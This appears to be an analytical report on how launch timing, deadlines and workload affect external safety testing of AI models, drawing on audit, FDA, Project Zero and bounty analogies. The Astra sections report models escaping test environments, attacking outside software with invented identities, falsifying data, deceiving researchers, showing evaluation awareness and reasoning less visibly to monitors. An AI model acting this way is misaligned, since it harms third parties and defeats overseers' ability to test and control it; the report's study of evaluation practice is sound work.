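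Auditors seem to know that audit quality suffers when they work long hours. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them for *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*. Respondents worked, on average, five hours a week beyond the point at which they thought quality began to fall, and often 20 hours beyond it at the height of the busy season.

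A crowded release calendar doesn't necessarily do severe damage to evaluations. *Does Audit Partner Workload Compression Affect Audit Quality?* (2020) found that partners with compressed workloads were less likely to attach a warning or reservation to their opinion of a company's accounts, and more likely to report late. But they were no more likely to receive official sanctions, perhaps because they gave more attention to high-risk areas. An AI evaluator could also focus on high-risk areas, but these would be harder to identify in advance in an unfamiliar model. The evaluator also couldn't deliver a pre-launch report late without missing the launch.

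### What evaluators can do about crowding

Automating tests reduces the wait most directly because it shortens each evaluation. When releases are irregular and average one every 11 days, cutting the average evaluation from ten days to eight reduces the wait from 75 days to 16. Making the releases regular instead would reduce it only to 30 days. This assumes that automation speeds up every evaluation by the same proportion. If it helps with ordinary models but not with unusual ones, cs will rise and the wait will fall by less.

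Evaluators already use automation to cover large numbers of models. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page ranks the model second of 148 on Epoch's capability index at launch, and the index has since grown to 248 models. Even so, some benchmark results are missing, including a chess-puzzle score for Gemini 3 Pro. Automated tests can also cover behaviour. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic ran an audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios on Opus 5.5. That was the developer's own audit, though, and running many scenarios doesn't solve the problem Apollo had with Opus 4.6, which kept stating that it was being tested.

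Evaluators can also test fewer models. METR's list has only four evaluations from August 2025 to September 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. The list doesn't include METR's reasons for reporting on these models and not others. In auditing, *Auditor workload compression and busy season portfolio changes* (López and Pitman, 2014) found that offices with more compressed workloads were more likely to change their list of busy-season clients.

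Evaluators could test only models that set new capability records. Keenable puts the average gap between new benchmark leaders at 28 days in July 2026, up from 16 at the end of 2025. If evaluations took ten days and the gaps were random, averaging 28 days, the wait would be only about four days. But this rule would exclude weaker open-weight models, which anyone can modify, and cheaper models that far more people may use.

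Advance notice helps evaluators decide how to assign staff. An evaluator that committed its staff to Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 might have held some back if it had known Fable 5 would arrive twelve days later.

Evaluators could also shorten waits by sharing work. Suppose two evaluators have separate queues, each with an average wait of 30 days, as in the first row of the table of waits. If they combined their queues and whichever was free took the next model, the average wait would fall to about 13 days. However, evaluators such as SecureBio and Apollo specialise in different risks, so they can't easily replace each other, and a new model gives all of them work at the same time. Developers would also have to let evaluators share unreleased models, and assigning each model to a single evaluator would remove the second opinion that Apollo and UK AISI provided on Opus 4.6.

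Adding staff helps only if they have the right experience or can acquire it in time. In the Korean audits, busy-season quality fell less when senior and junior auditors did more of the work, but a larger share of hours from partners or outside specialists did not have this effect. New staff also need work between launches. When the three developers launch on days 0, 2 and 5, an evaluator with three teams could start testing each model as it arrives, but each team would have a new model to test for only ten days in every sixty.

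## How a fixed launch date affects testing

Even an evaluator with only one model to test can run out of time if the developer finishes that model late but keeps the launch date. Outside testing usually comes near the end of development, so earlier delays tend to shorten it.

Suppose a developer with a fixed launch date plans 80 working days of development followed by a 20-day access window. The evaluator needs the first four days of the window for set-up.

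| Development overrun | Access window left | Testing days left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 16 |
| 4 days (5%) | 16 days | 12 |
| 8 days (10%) | 12 days | 8 |
| 16 days (20%) | 4 days | 0 |

A 10% overrun in development halves the testing time. The developer can prevent this by sending the evaluator an earlier checkpoint while it finishes the model, or by postponing the launch.

Postponing a launch is harder once the public knows the date. Customers may have planned around it, and the press may treat the delay as a failure, as it did with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Suppose launching a dangerous model would cost the developer $1 billion, and a two-week delay would prevent that loss. If the delay costs $50 million while the date is secret, the developer should postpone whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If breaking a public promise raises the cost of the delay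 to $150 million, the threshold rises to 15%. An evaluator who convinced the developer that the chance was 10% would get the launch postponed if the date were secret, but not if it were public.

Late findings are also harder to act on. If an evaluator reports a problem three weeks before launch, the developer may have time to fix it and the evaluator may have time to check the fix. If the report comes on the last day, the developer can only postpone, restrict the release or describe the problem in the system card. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after saying it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but UK AISI had been unable to test the final version. OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak on record. More time might have let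 UK AISI check this itself.

A public date could also protect testing if the developer published a testing plan with it. For a launch on 30 June, the developer might promise UK AISI the final checkpoint by 1 June. If the checkpoint arrived on 15 June, outsiders could see that UK AISI had lost two weeks. Without a published plan, they can't tell whether the developer cut a test short or scheduled a short one from the start.

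A launch date alone commits the developer only to launching. A promised access window protects the evaluator, and a developer can promise one without naming a date. For example, it could commit to launching no sooner than 20 working days after UK AISI receives the final checkpoint. If development overran by eight days, the launch would move by eight days and the testing time would stay the same.

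### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that some of the company's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a May launch date. The staff completed the tests in one week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

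OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but agreed that the schedule had been squeezed and said the company was rethinking its approach.

These complaints were about OpenAI's own tests. They don't show that outside red-teamers, who had been using versions of GPT-4o since early March, were equally rushed. The public didn't get a full account of the testing until OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The fixed launch date didn't make skipped steps visible in this case, because OpenAI hadn't tied the publication of its test results to that date.

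OpenAI had announced the May event only three days beforehand, so most of the pressure must have come from a private deadline. A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025 alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch up to the day before Google's I/O conference. If that is true, the predictable date of a rival's event shortened the testing of OpenAI's model.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to launch the following week. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

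OpenAI attributed the shorter testing times to efficiency gains, including more automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". People also told the newspaper that OpenAI often tested earlier checkpoints instead of the final model. The company said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released.

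Automation can explain part of the reduction, since software runs a fixed set of tests much faster than experts do. It is a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester's concern about dangers that people had noticed only after long use. But some evaluators had more time than the report might suggest. METR, for example, worked on o3 for about three weeks, though it called this a relatively short time and said that more effort might have drawn better performance from the model.

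Both cases are evidence that a developer's internal deadline can leave less time for testing. They can't show how much worse a public deadline would be, because neither involved an exact date that the public had known for months.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In July, it disclosed that models in testing, not including Astra, had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached "Critical" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

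OpenAI gave no release date. It said it would strengthen its security, pause work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard, and have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its "plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. So OpenAI may have had a date in mind, but it hadn't promised one publicly.

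| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI warns that it can't rule out Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI says that many Astra workloads are still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, judges its safeguards sufficient and promises a release "soon" |
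| 3 September | OpenAI launches Astra to a limited group and publishes the system card |
| 9 September | OpenAI revises the system card to explain the limits of its alignment tests more fully |

Not all of the delay became extra testing time. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models. It also had to move training and evaluations into more secure computing environments. Some of the 27 days between the warning and the launch were therefore spent making it safe to test Astra.

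Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. The company added a replacement benchmark built from 20 more recent flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Its security experts also had Astra attack a well-defended browser without giving it any ideas. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. A shorter testing period might have ended with the flawed result, before anyone knew whether Astra could break into the official release.

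Several outside groups also tested Astra before launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes their main findings. The most worrying result came from UK AISI, which placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs.

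OpenAI's own test for similar behaviour had found no attacks. That test offered Astra a forbidden shortcut inside the exercise, while UK AISI's offered a route out through the internet. UK AISI had a different idea of what might go wrong, and it found a problem that OpenAI's test had missed. But Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and this may be the only reason it attacked. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI launched the model.

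UK AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra's reasoning. It found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems without writing out its thoughts, which leaves a monitor less to read. But it didn't finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitors during long tasks, and it said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and Astra showed so much evaluation awareness. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

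The system card doesn't give dates for Apollo's three days of testing. They may have come late because a near-final version of Astra didn't exist until shortly before launch. Either way, Apollo didn't have enough time to reach a firm conclusion, even though the launch was delayed by several weeks and had no public deadline. Postponing a launch helps evaluators only if the developer gives them some of the extra time.

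Outside evaluators seem to have had little influence on the delay. OpenAI issued its warning after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Irregular later found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's results alone would have given OpenAI a weaker case for calling Astra Critical.

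OpenAI kept its promise to involve outside testers, and readers could check this in the system card. It had made the promise without naming a launch date, which weakens the argument that a public date is necessary to hold a developer to its testing plans. But OpenAI hadn't said how long each group would get, so nobody could say that three days broke the promise.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after launching its predecessor, Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the company had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

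Gangwar describes the release as cancelled, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as delayed. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

NPR reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator had tested the model by then. If evaluators usually get access two or three weeks before launch, they might not yet have had access in late September to a model due in October. Internal testers started earlier, so they could stop the launch before outside evaluators would normally have had access.

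OpenAI hadn't publicly promised GPT-6.1 Astra for a particular day, which probably made it easier to postpone the model. The timing also made a delay less damaging. Altman was among the industry leaders calling for a slowdown, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. Postponing a model may have looked responsible that week, but in a quieter month it might have looked like a technical failure. The case shows that a developer will sometimes give up a private target date over safety concerns, but OpenAI might have done the same with a public one.

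### Drug reviews and company audits

Drug regulation provides many more decisions to study than AI launches do. Since the early 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. In 2008, the FDA aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

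Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after the FDA's drug-review deadlines began, approvals became concentrated in the weeks just before them. In the original results, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's strongest. These estimates were very uncertain because both outcomes are rare, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

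The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Its officials also pointed out that it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, drugs approved at other times were a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

Carpenter accepted that the study contained mistakes but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others. Carpenter maintained that the conclusion still held, but 15% of 88 is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them would noticeably change the result.

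The dispute continued after Carpenter and three other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the follow-up left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link) and contained several clear data errors. One possible confounder is how hard a drug is to review. A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to assess, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later, even if nobody rushes. AI evaluations have the same problem, because a model that behaves strangely takes longer to test and may also be more dangerous.

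An AI launch date is stricter than the FDA's deadlines in one respect, because a developer that announces one has already said it will release the model. The FDA promised only to make a decision by a certain date, and it could still reject the drug or ask for more evidence.

Company audits offer a test of how deadlines affect checking, because a regulator changed the deadline. The SEC used to give US-listed companies 90 days after the end of their financial year to file audited annual reports. It cut this to 75 days for all but the smaller companies, starting with financial years that ended in mid-December 2003 or later. Three years later, it cut the limit to 60 days for the largest companies.

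Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit Time Pressure and Earnings Quality*, used these changes as a natural experiment, since the new rules forced some auditors to work faster. They found that earnings quality, meaning how well reported profits reflect a company's real performance, fell more where auditors had to speed up. This design addresses one weakness of the drug study, because the SEC set the deadlines for whole groups of companies rather than according to how difficult each audit was.

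At about the same time, though, auditors of many of the same companies took on a lot of extra work because, from late 2004, they also had to report on the companies' internal financial controls. Some of the decline may be due to this work rather than the shorter deadline.

The first cut removed a sixth of the time, equivalent to losing a little over three days of a 20-day access window. The SEC adopted the rule in September 2002, which gave auditors more than a year to prepare. If the finding is right, this notice didn't fully make up for the lost time, probably because auditors can't check December accounts in October. Evaluators likewise can't test a checkpoint before it exists.

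### Project Zero's 90-day deadline

A deadline can also put pressure on the company that made the product. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for security flaws in widely used software, including other companies' software. Since 2014 it has reported each flaw privately to the vendor, which then has 90 days to release a fix. After that, Project Zero publishes the details even if there is no fix. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days.

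Project Zero has changed the policy several times:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Vendors get up to 14 more days if they have a fix scheduled within that time |
| 2020 | Project Zero waits the full 90 days before publishing, even if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner |
| 2021 | If the vendor fixes a flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details |
| 2025 | About a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details |

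The 2020 change gave vendors time to make a more thorough fix, since releasing one early no longer meant the details came out early. The 2021 change gave users more time to install it. People may meet a deadline by doing the job badly, and a fixed launch date causes this problem for evaluators just as Project Zero's deadline did for vendors.

Vendors usually met the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2019, Project Zero counted 1,434 flaws under the policy. Vendors fixed 1,224 of them within 90 days and another 174 in the 14-day extension, or 97.5% in total. Project Zero published the other 36 without a fix. The average time to fix a flaw also fell, from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. These figures don't prove that the deadline caused the improvement, because Project Zero had no comparison group of flaws without a deadline. Vendors might also take a report from Google more seriously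 than one from an unknown researcher.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) explains why a deadline might be needed. In its mathematical model, a public body decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and a vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor bears only part of the harm that attacks do to its customers, so it usually takes longer than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes the vendor to work faster, but publishing the flaw too early exposes customers while they have no patch. Allowing more time doesn't always produce a better patch in the model.

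Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) then measured how vendors behaved, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, customers would wait 100 days on average, and raising that chance to 2.5% would cut the wait to 40 days.

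Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that someone other than CERT/CC had published. Who sets the deadline therefore seems to matter, and a government body such as UK AISI might get a faster response from AI developers than an academic would. But CERT/CC may have handled more serious flaws, which vendors tend to fix sooner.

### Whether evaluators could set a deadline

Project Zero can buy or download the software it tests, so it doesn't need the vendor's permission, and Google pays its staff whether or not the vendor likes the findings. Evaluators of unreleased models need the developer's permission, and their agreements can let the developer block publication of findings, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator that published a blocked finding could face legal action and would probably not get access to the next model.

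Before accepting access, evaluators could ask for the right to publish their conclusions. The agreement might let them publish 30 days after reporting to the developer, and let the developer remove only trade secrets and details that would help attackers. A developer could refuse and choose a less demanding evaluator, so it would be more likely to agree if several respected evaluators asked together. They would have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants the public to trust its safety claims needs testers the public trusts.

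A ninety-day deadline would be too long for most AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new flagship roughly every two months. If the ninety days began at launch, a newer model would often have replaced the old one before the evaluator could publish. Counting from the day of the report would help only if the evaluator had the model well before launch.

Some AI problems are also harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. A developer may be able to block a particular jailbreak within days, and publishing it too soon would help attackers, as with a software flaw. A tendency to deceive users may require retraining, and the developer might not know how to remove it. Publishing that finding would help attackers less, and users would benefit from knowing about the problem even without a fix. Evaluators would probably need separate deadlines for publishing the two kinds of findings.

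Open-weight models are closer to Project Zero's situation because anyone can test them after release without the developer's permission, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. But the developer can't recall the weights, so a deadline could pressure it to change only future versions.

Project Zero's 2025 change may be the easiest part for evaluators to copy. An evaluator could publish the name of the model, the dates of its access and a list of the tests it hadn't finished, without revealing any results. Developers would have less reason to object to this than to the release of unwelcome findings. OpenAI has already published some of this information in the Astra system card, which gives the length of Apollo's testing period and says that UK AISI left some tests unfinished. If evaluators had a standing right to publish these facts on launch day, a developer couldn't hide a short testing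 period by leaving it out of the system card.

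## What independent researchers do after launch

For academics and independent testers without early access, the dates that matter most are the launch and the day the developer withdraws the model.

Outsiders can work quickly after a launch if they are prepared. METR published a report on DeepSeek-R1 on 5 March 2025, about six weeks after the model came out, without DeepSeek's involvement. METR already had its tasks and software. A university team that starts designing a study on launch day needs much longer.

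### An academic study from launch to publication

Suppose a university team decided on the day GPT-5 launched to test whether it helped junior doctors make better diagnoses. The first four durations in this timetable are invented. The last is the median time journals took to publish an article online after receiving it (Gabashvili, 2026, *When Technology Outruns Science*).

| Stage | Length | Ends | OpenAI's newest flagship by then |
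|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 28 days | 4 Sep 2025 | GPT-5 |
| Ethics approval | 56 days | 30 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 |
| Recruiting doctors and running the tests | 70 days | 8 Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| Analysis and writing | 56 days | 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| Peer review and publication | 137 days | 20 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 |

By the time the article appears, OpenAI has launched five newer flagship models, two of them while the team was still testing. To add GPT-5.2 to the study, the team would have to recruit more doctors, because the first group has already seen the cases. A team that only needed to run software could repeat its tests in days.

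Advance notice would help with the early stages. If OpenAI had announced the launch date three months ahead, the team could have finished its design and ethics application before launch, provided the ethics board would approve a study of a model nobody outside OpenAI had used. The article would then have appeared 84 days sooner, on 27 April 2026, when there were four flagships newer than GPT-5 instead of five. That would have saved about a quarter of the time, but the study would still have been out of date when it appeared.

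Regular launches could also let the team fit its test runs between two releases, but only if the runs are shorter than the gap. OpenAI's flagship releases have been about 69 days apart on average.

### How old the tested models are

Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested general-purpose language models, and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 474 days. OpenAI launches an average of about seven flagship models in that time.

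| Year of publication | Median age of the newest model tested | Share published after a successor came out |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 97% |

Part of the early rise was inevitable because researchers in 2023 had few older chatbots to test. The 2026 figures are more informative. The median age fell slightly, but an even larger share of papers described a model that already had a successor.

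Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem. For journal articles with known submission dates, the newest model tested was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the article. Of the articles published after that model's successor was released, 81% were also submitted after the successor's release. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for review, tested models with a median age of 218 days.

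Posting a paper early doesn't guarantee that it tests a recent model. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 hand-picked studies, including three preprints, all posted on 15 July 2026, whose newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. It also found a journal article published three days after acceptance whose newest model was about 287 days old.

Researchers may be choosing old models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in 5,775 medical papers. The average lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tested models with a median age of 21 months, compared with three months for preprints. But 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer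 had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs. Bin Tareaf and colleagues concluded that the lag comes mainly from the choice of model rather than the time careful research takes.

I think this conclusion is too strong. The main measure seems to treat a study as if it had tested the latest release in the model family it names. A trial that spent 18 months on an early Claude model would therefore appear current if Anthropic had just released a new one. The comparison also included only 22 trials of model families still in development.

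Gabashvili's data are also inconclusive. The median model age at submission was 315 days in studies that relied on human assessors and 261 days in automated studies. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Gabashvili could classify only 40% of the studies. The adjusted estimate ranged from 21% younger to 69% older for models in the human-assessed studies, so slow human work could still have a substantial effect.

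There is better evidence that many researchers are behind the frontier before they start writing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models tested in 12,668 papers with the best model available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and it grew by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 7.9 points higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

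Most papers didn't report when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have exaggerated the overall gap, or researchers who report dates carefully may also choose newer models. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't examine why researchers chose older models, though cost, familiarity and access could all be reasons. Earlier notice of launches would help researchers who want the newest model and can't get ready in time, but it would do little for a team that chose an old model because it was cheap.

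Iacono distinguishes a model's age from whether a particular claim about it is still current. The statement that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 stays true after the next launch, but it may become wrong if it is generalized to "language models score 68%." Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts they studied draw conclusions about AI in general. Findings about how far people trust a model, or how a hospital uses one, may stay current longer than a test score.

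Scientists also seem to be moving on from models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models as research tools. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of 2023 models peaked after about 18 months. The period in which use stayed above half its peak became 23% shorter with each later release year. The estimates exclude models whose use was still rising, which makes recent models look shorter-lived, but they cover 57 of the 62. Fewer scientists may therefore still be using a model when an academic evaluator publishes results on it.

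### When the developer withdraws a model

Retirement limits the time other researchers have to repeat a test on the same model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) compiles retirement dates from developers' notices. Some of these, combined with the dates given earlier, show how long recent models remain available.

| Model | Launch | Retirement | Time available |
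|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 360 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 491 days |

A paper published 474 days after launch, the median in Gabashvili's data, would appear after three of these models had been retired and 17 days before the planned retirement of GPT-5. The hypothetical study of junior doctors would leave more time, but other teams would still have less than five months to repeat it. The original team needed 154 days for design, approval and testing, so a repeat on the same schedule would not finish in time.

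Wolfrath and colleagues found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. About 42% of the mentions were of a model that the developer had withdrawn by publication or was due to withdraw within the next two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

Researchers who study language processing also lose access to models they have used. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, searched 74,029 papers in the field and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, about a third of those papers had used at least one model that its developer had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies had been shut down. Some researchers can still check saved answers for scoring mistakes,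 but nobody can ask the original model a new question through an official service.

Testing a replacement model doesn't replicate the original study. If GPT-5.6 gives the same result as GPT-5, the finding probably applies more widely. If it doesn't, the original result may have been wrong or the models may differ, and researchers can't tell which without access to GPT-5. Few researchers test a successor at all. Iacono found only three studies out of 40 that had clearly done so.

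Developers often provide fixed versions, called snapshots, with a date in the name. A snapshot protects a study from silent updates, but only until the developer retires it. Authors also have to report which version they used, and Dong and colleagues found an exact version in just 14% of mentions. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* lists dated identifiers for most of its models, but one entry is "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that can point to a different version after each update.

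Anthropic gives two months' notice before retiring a model, which is enough time to repeat an automated test and save the answers, but not to run another study with doctors. Researchers who ignore the notice lose access to the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, where Java programmers largely ignore warnings that a feature is out of date.

Longer access would help researchers more than longer notice. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which a developer lets approved researchers do more than ordinary users through a controlled interface. A developer could keep retired models available in the same way. Dong and colleagues note that keeping models online costs more as the number of models grows, so continuous service may be too expensive. But a developer could run each retired model for one announced week every three months. Research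 teams could then plan replications around those weeks, and a predictable timetable would help them more than it does at launch.

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing an open-weight model's weights alongside the paper when a result has to remain checkable for years. This doesn't help researchers studying a closed model such as GPT-5.

### Bounties that open at launch

Bounty hunters can start sooner than academics because they don't have to design a study or wait for a journal. Even so, OpenAI's early biology bounties began well after launch. The *Bio Bug Bounty* for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks for users, opened after the product was in use. In the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applications opened 18 days after GPT-5 launched and testing began 40 days after.

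OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 came out, sooner than with the previous model OpenAI covered. The company offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all five biological safety questions. Only vetted applicants could take part, and they had to test the model in the Codex desktop app.

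On 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 launched, OpenAI turned its bio bug bounty contest into a standing private programme and doubled the main reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, *Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026). Earlier applicants didn't need to reapply. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were both in scope until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 after that. A researcher with a half-finished attack on GPT-5.5 therefore had 18 days to complete it or find out whether it also worked on GPT-5.6.

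A standing programme lets hunters do more of the set-up work before launch, because OpenAI has already vetted them and agreed terms. They can start on a new model as soon as OpenAI adds it, even if the launch is a surprise. But the public learns less from this than from an academic study, because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the GPT-5.5 rules covered all their prompts and findings.

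### Whether each launch brings hunters back

Research on ordinary software bounties suggests that hunters prefer new targets. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies pay for reports of security flaws. Most programmes received a rush of reports in their first weeks. After that, the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme opened. By this formula, the rate falls to about 44% of its week 1 level by week 8 and 28% by week 24.

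Individual hunters also run out of ideas. Each extra flaw in the same software is harder to find, and the higher rewards for later finds don't make up for the lower chance of success, so it makes sense to move to a new programme. In the simplest version of the study's analysis, each programme that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme.

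Frequent model launches could renew hunters' attention or divide it among models. Suppose a developer launches three models eight weeks apart, and hunters drop the old model each time. If every launch attracts the same initial rush, the formula gives about 43% more finds over 24 weeks than a single launch would. If the second and third launches attract only 55% as much interest as the first, the advantage disappears. The extra finds would span three models, so hunters would examine each one less thoroughly. If three rival developers launch in the same week, they may compete for the same hunters.

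The HackerOne data can't show whether regular launches would work better, because new programmes opened at random intervals and hunters could not have planned around them. The average gap was about 57 days, close to the gap between flagship releases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Maillart and colleagues advise companies to publicise major updates and perhaps raise rewards temporarily, to bring another rush of activity to an existing programme. OpenAI did something similar when it doubled the reward for GPT-5.6. They also recommend recruiting new people instead of concentrating on those who have already done well, because newcomers may notice what others missed. A standing list of vetted hunters makes each launch easier but could leave the same people testing every model. OpenAI's rolling applications would reduce this risk if they bring in enough newcomers.

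### Firefox's move to six-week releases

Mozilla's Firefox browser allows a before-and-after comparison because it switched to a fixed release schedule. Mozilla used to release a major version about once a year, at irregular intervals. Starting with version 5 in June 2011, it released one every six weeks.

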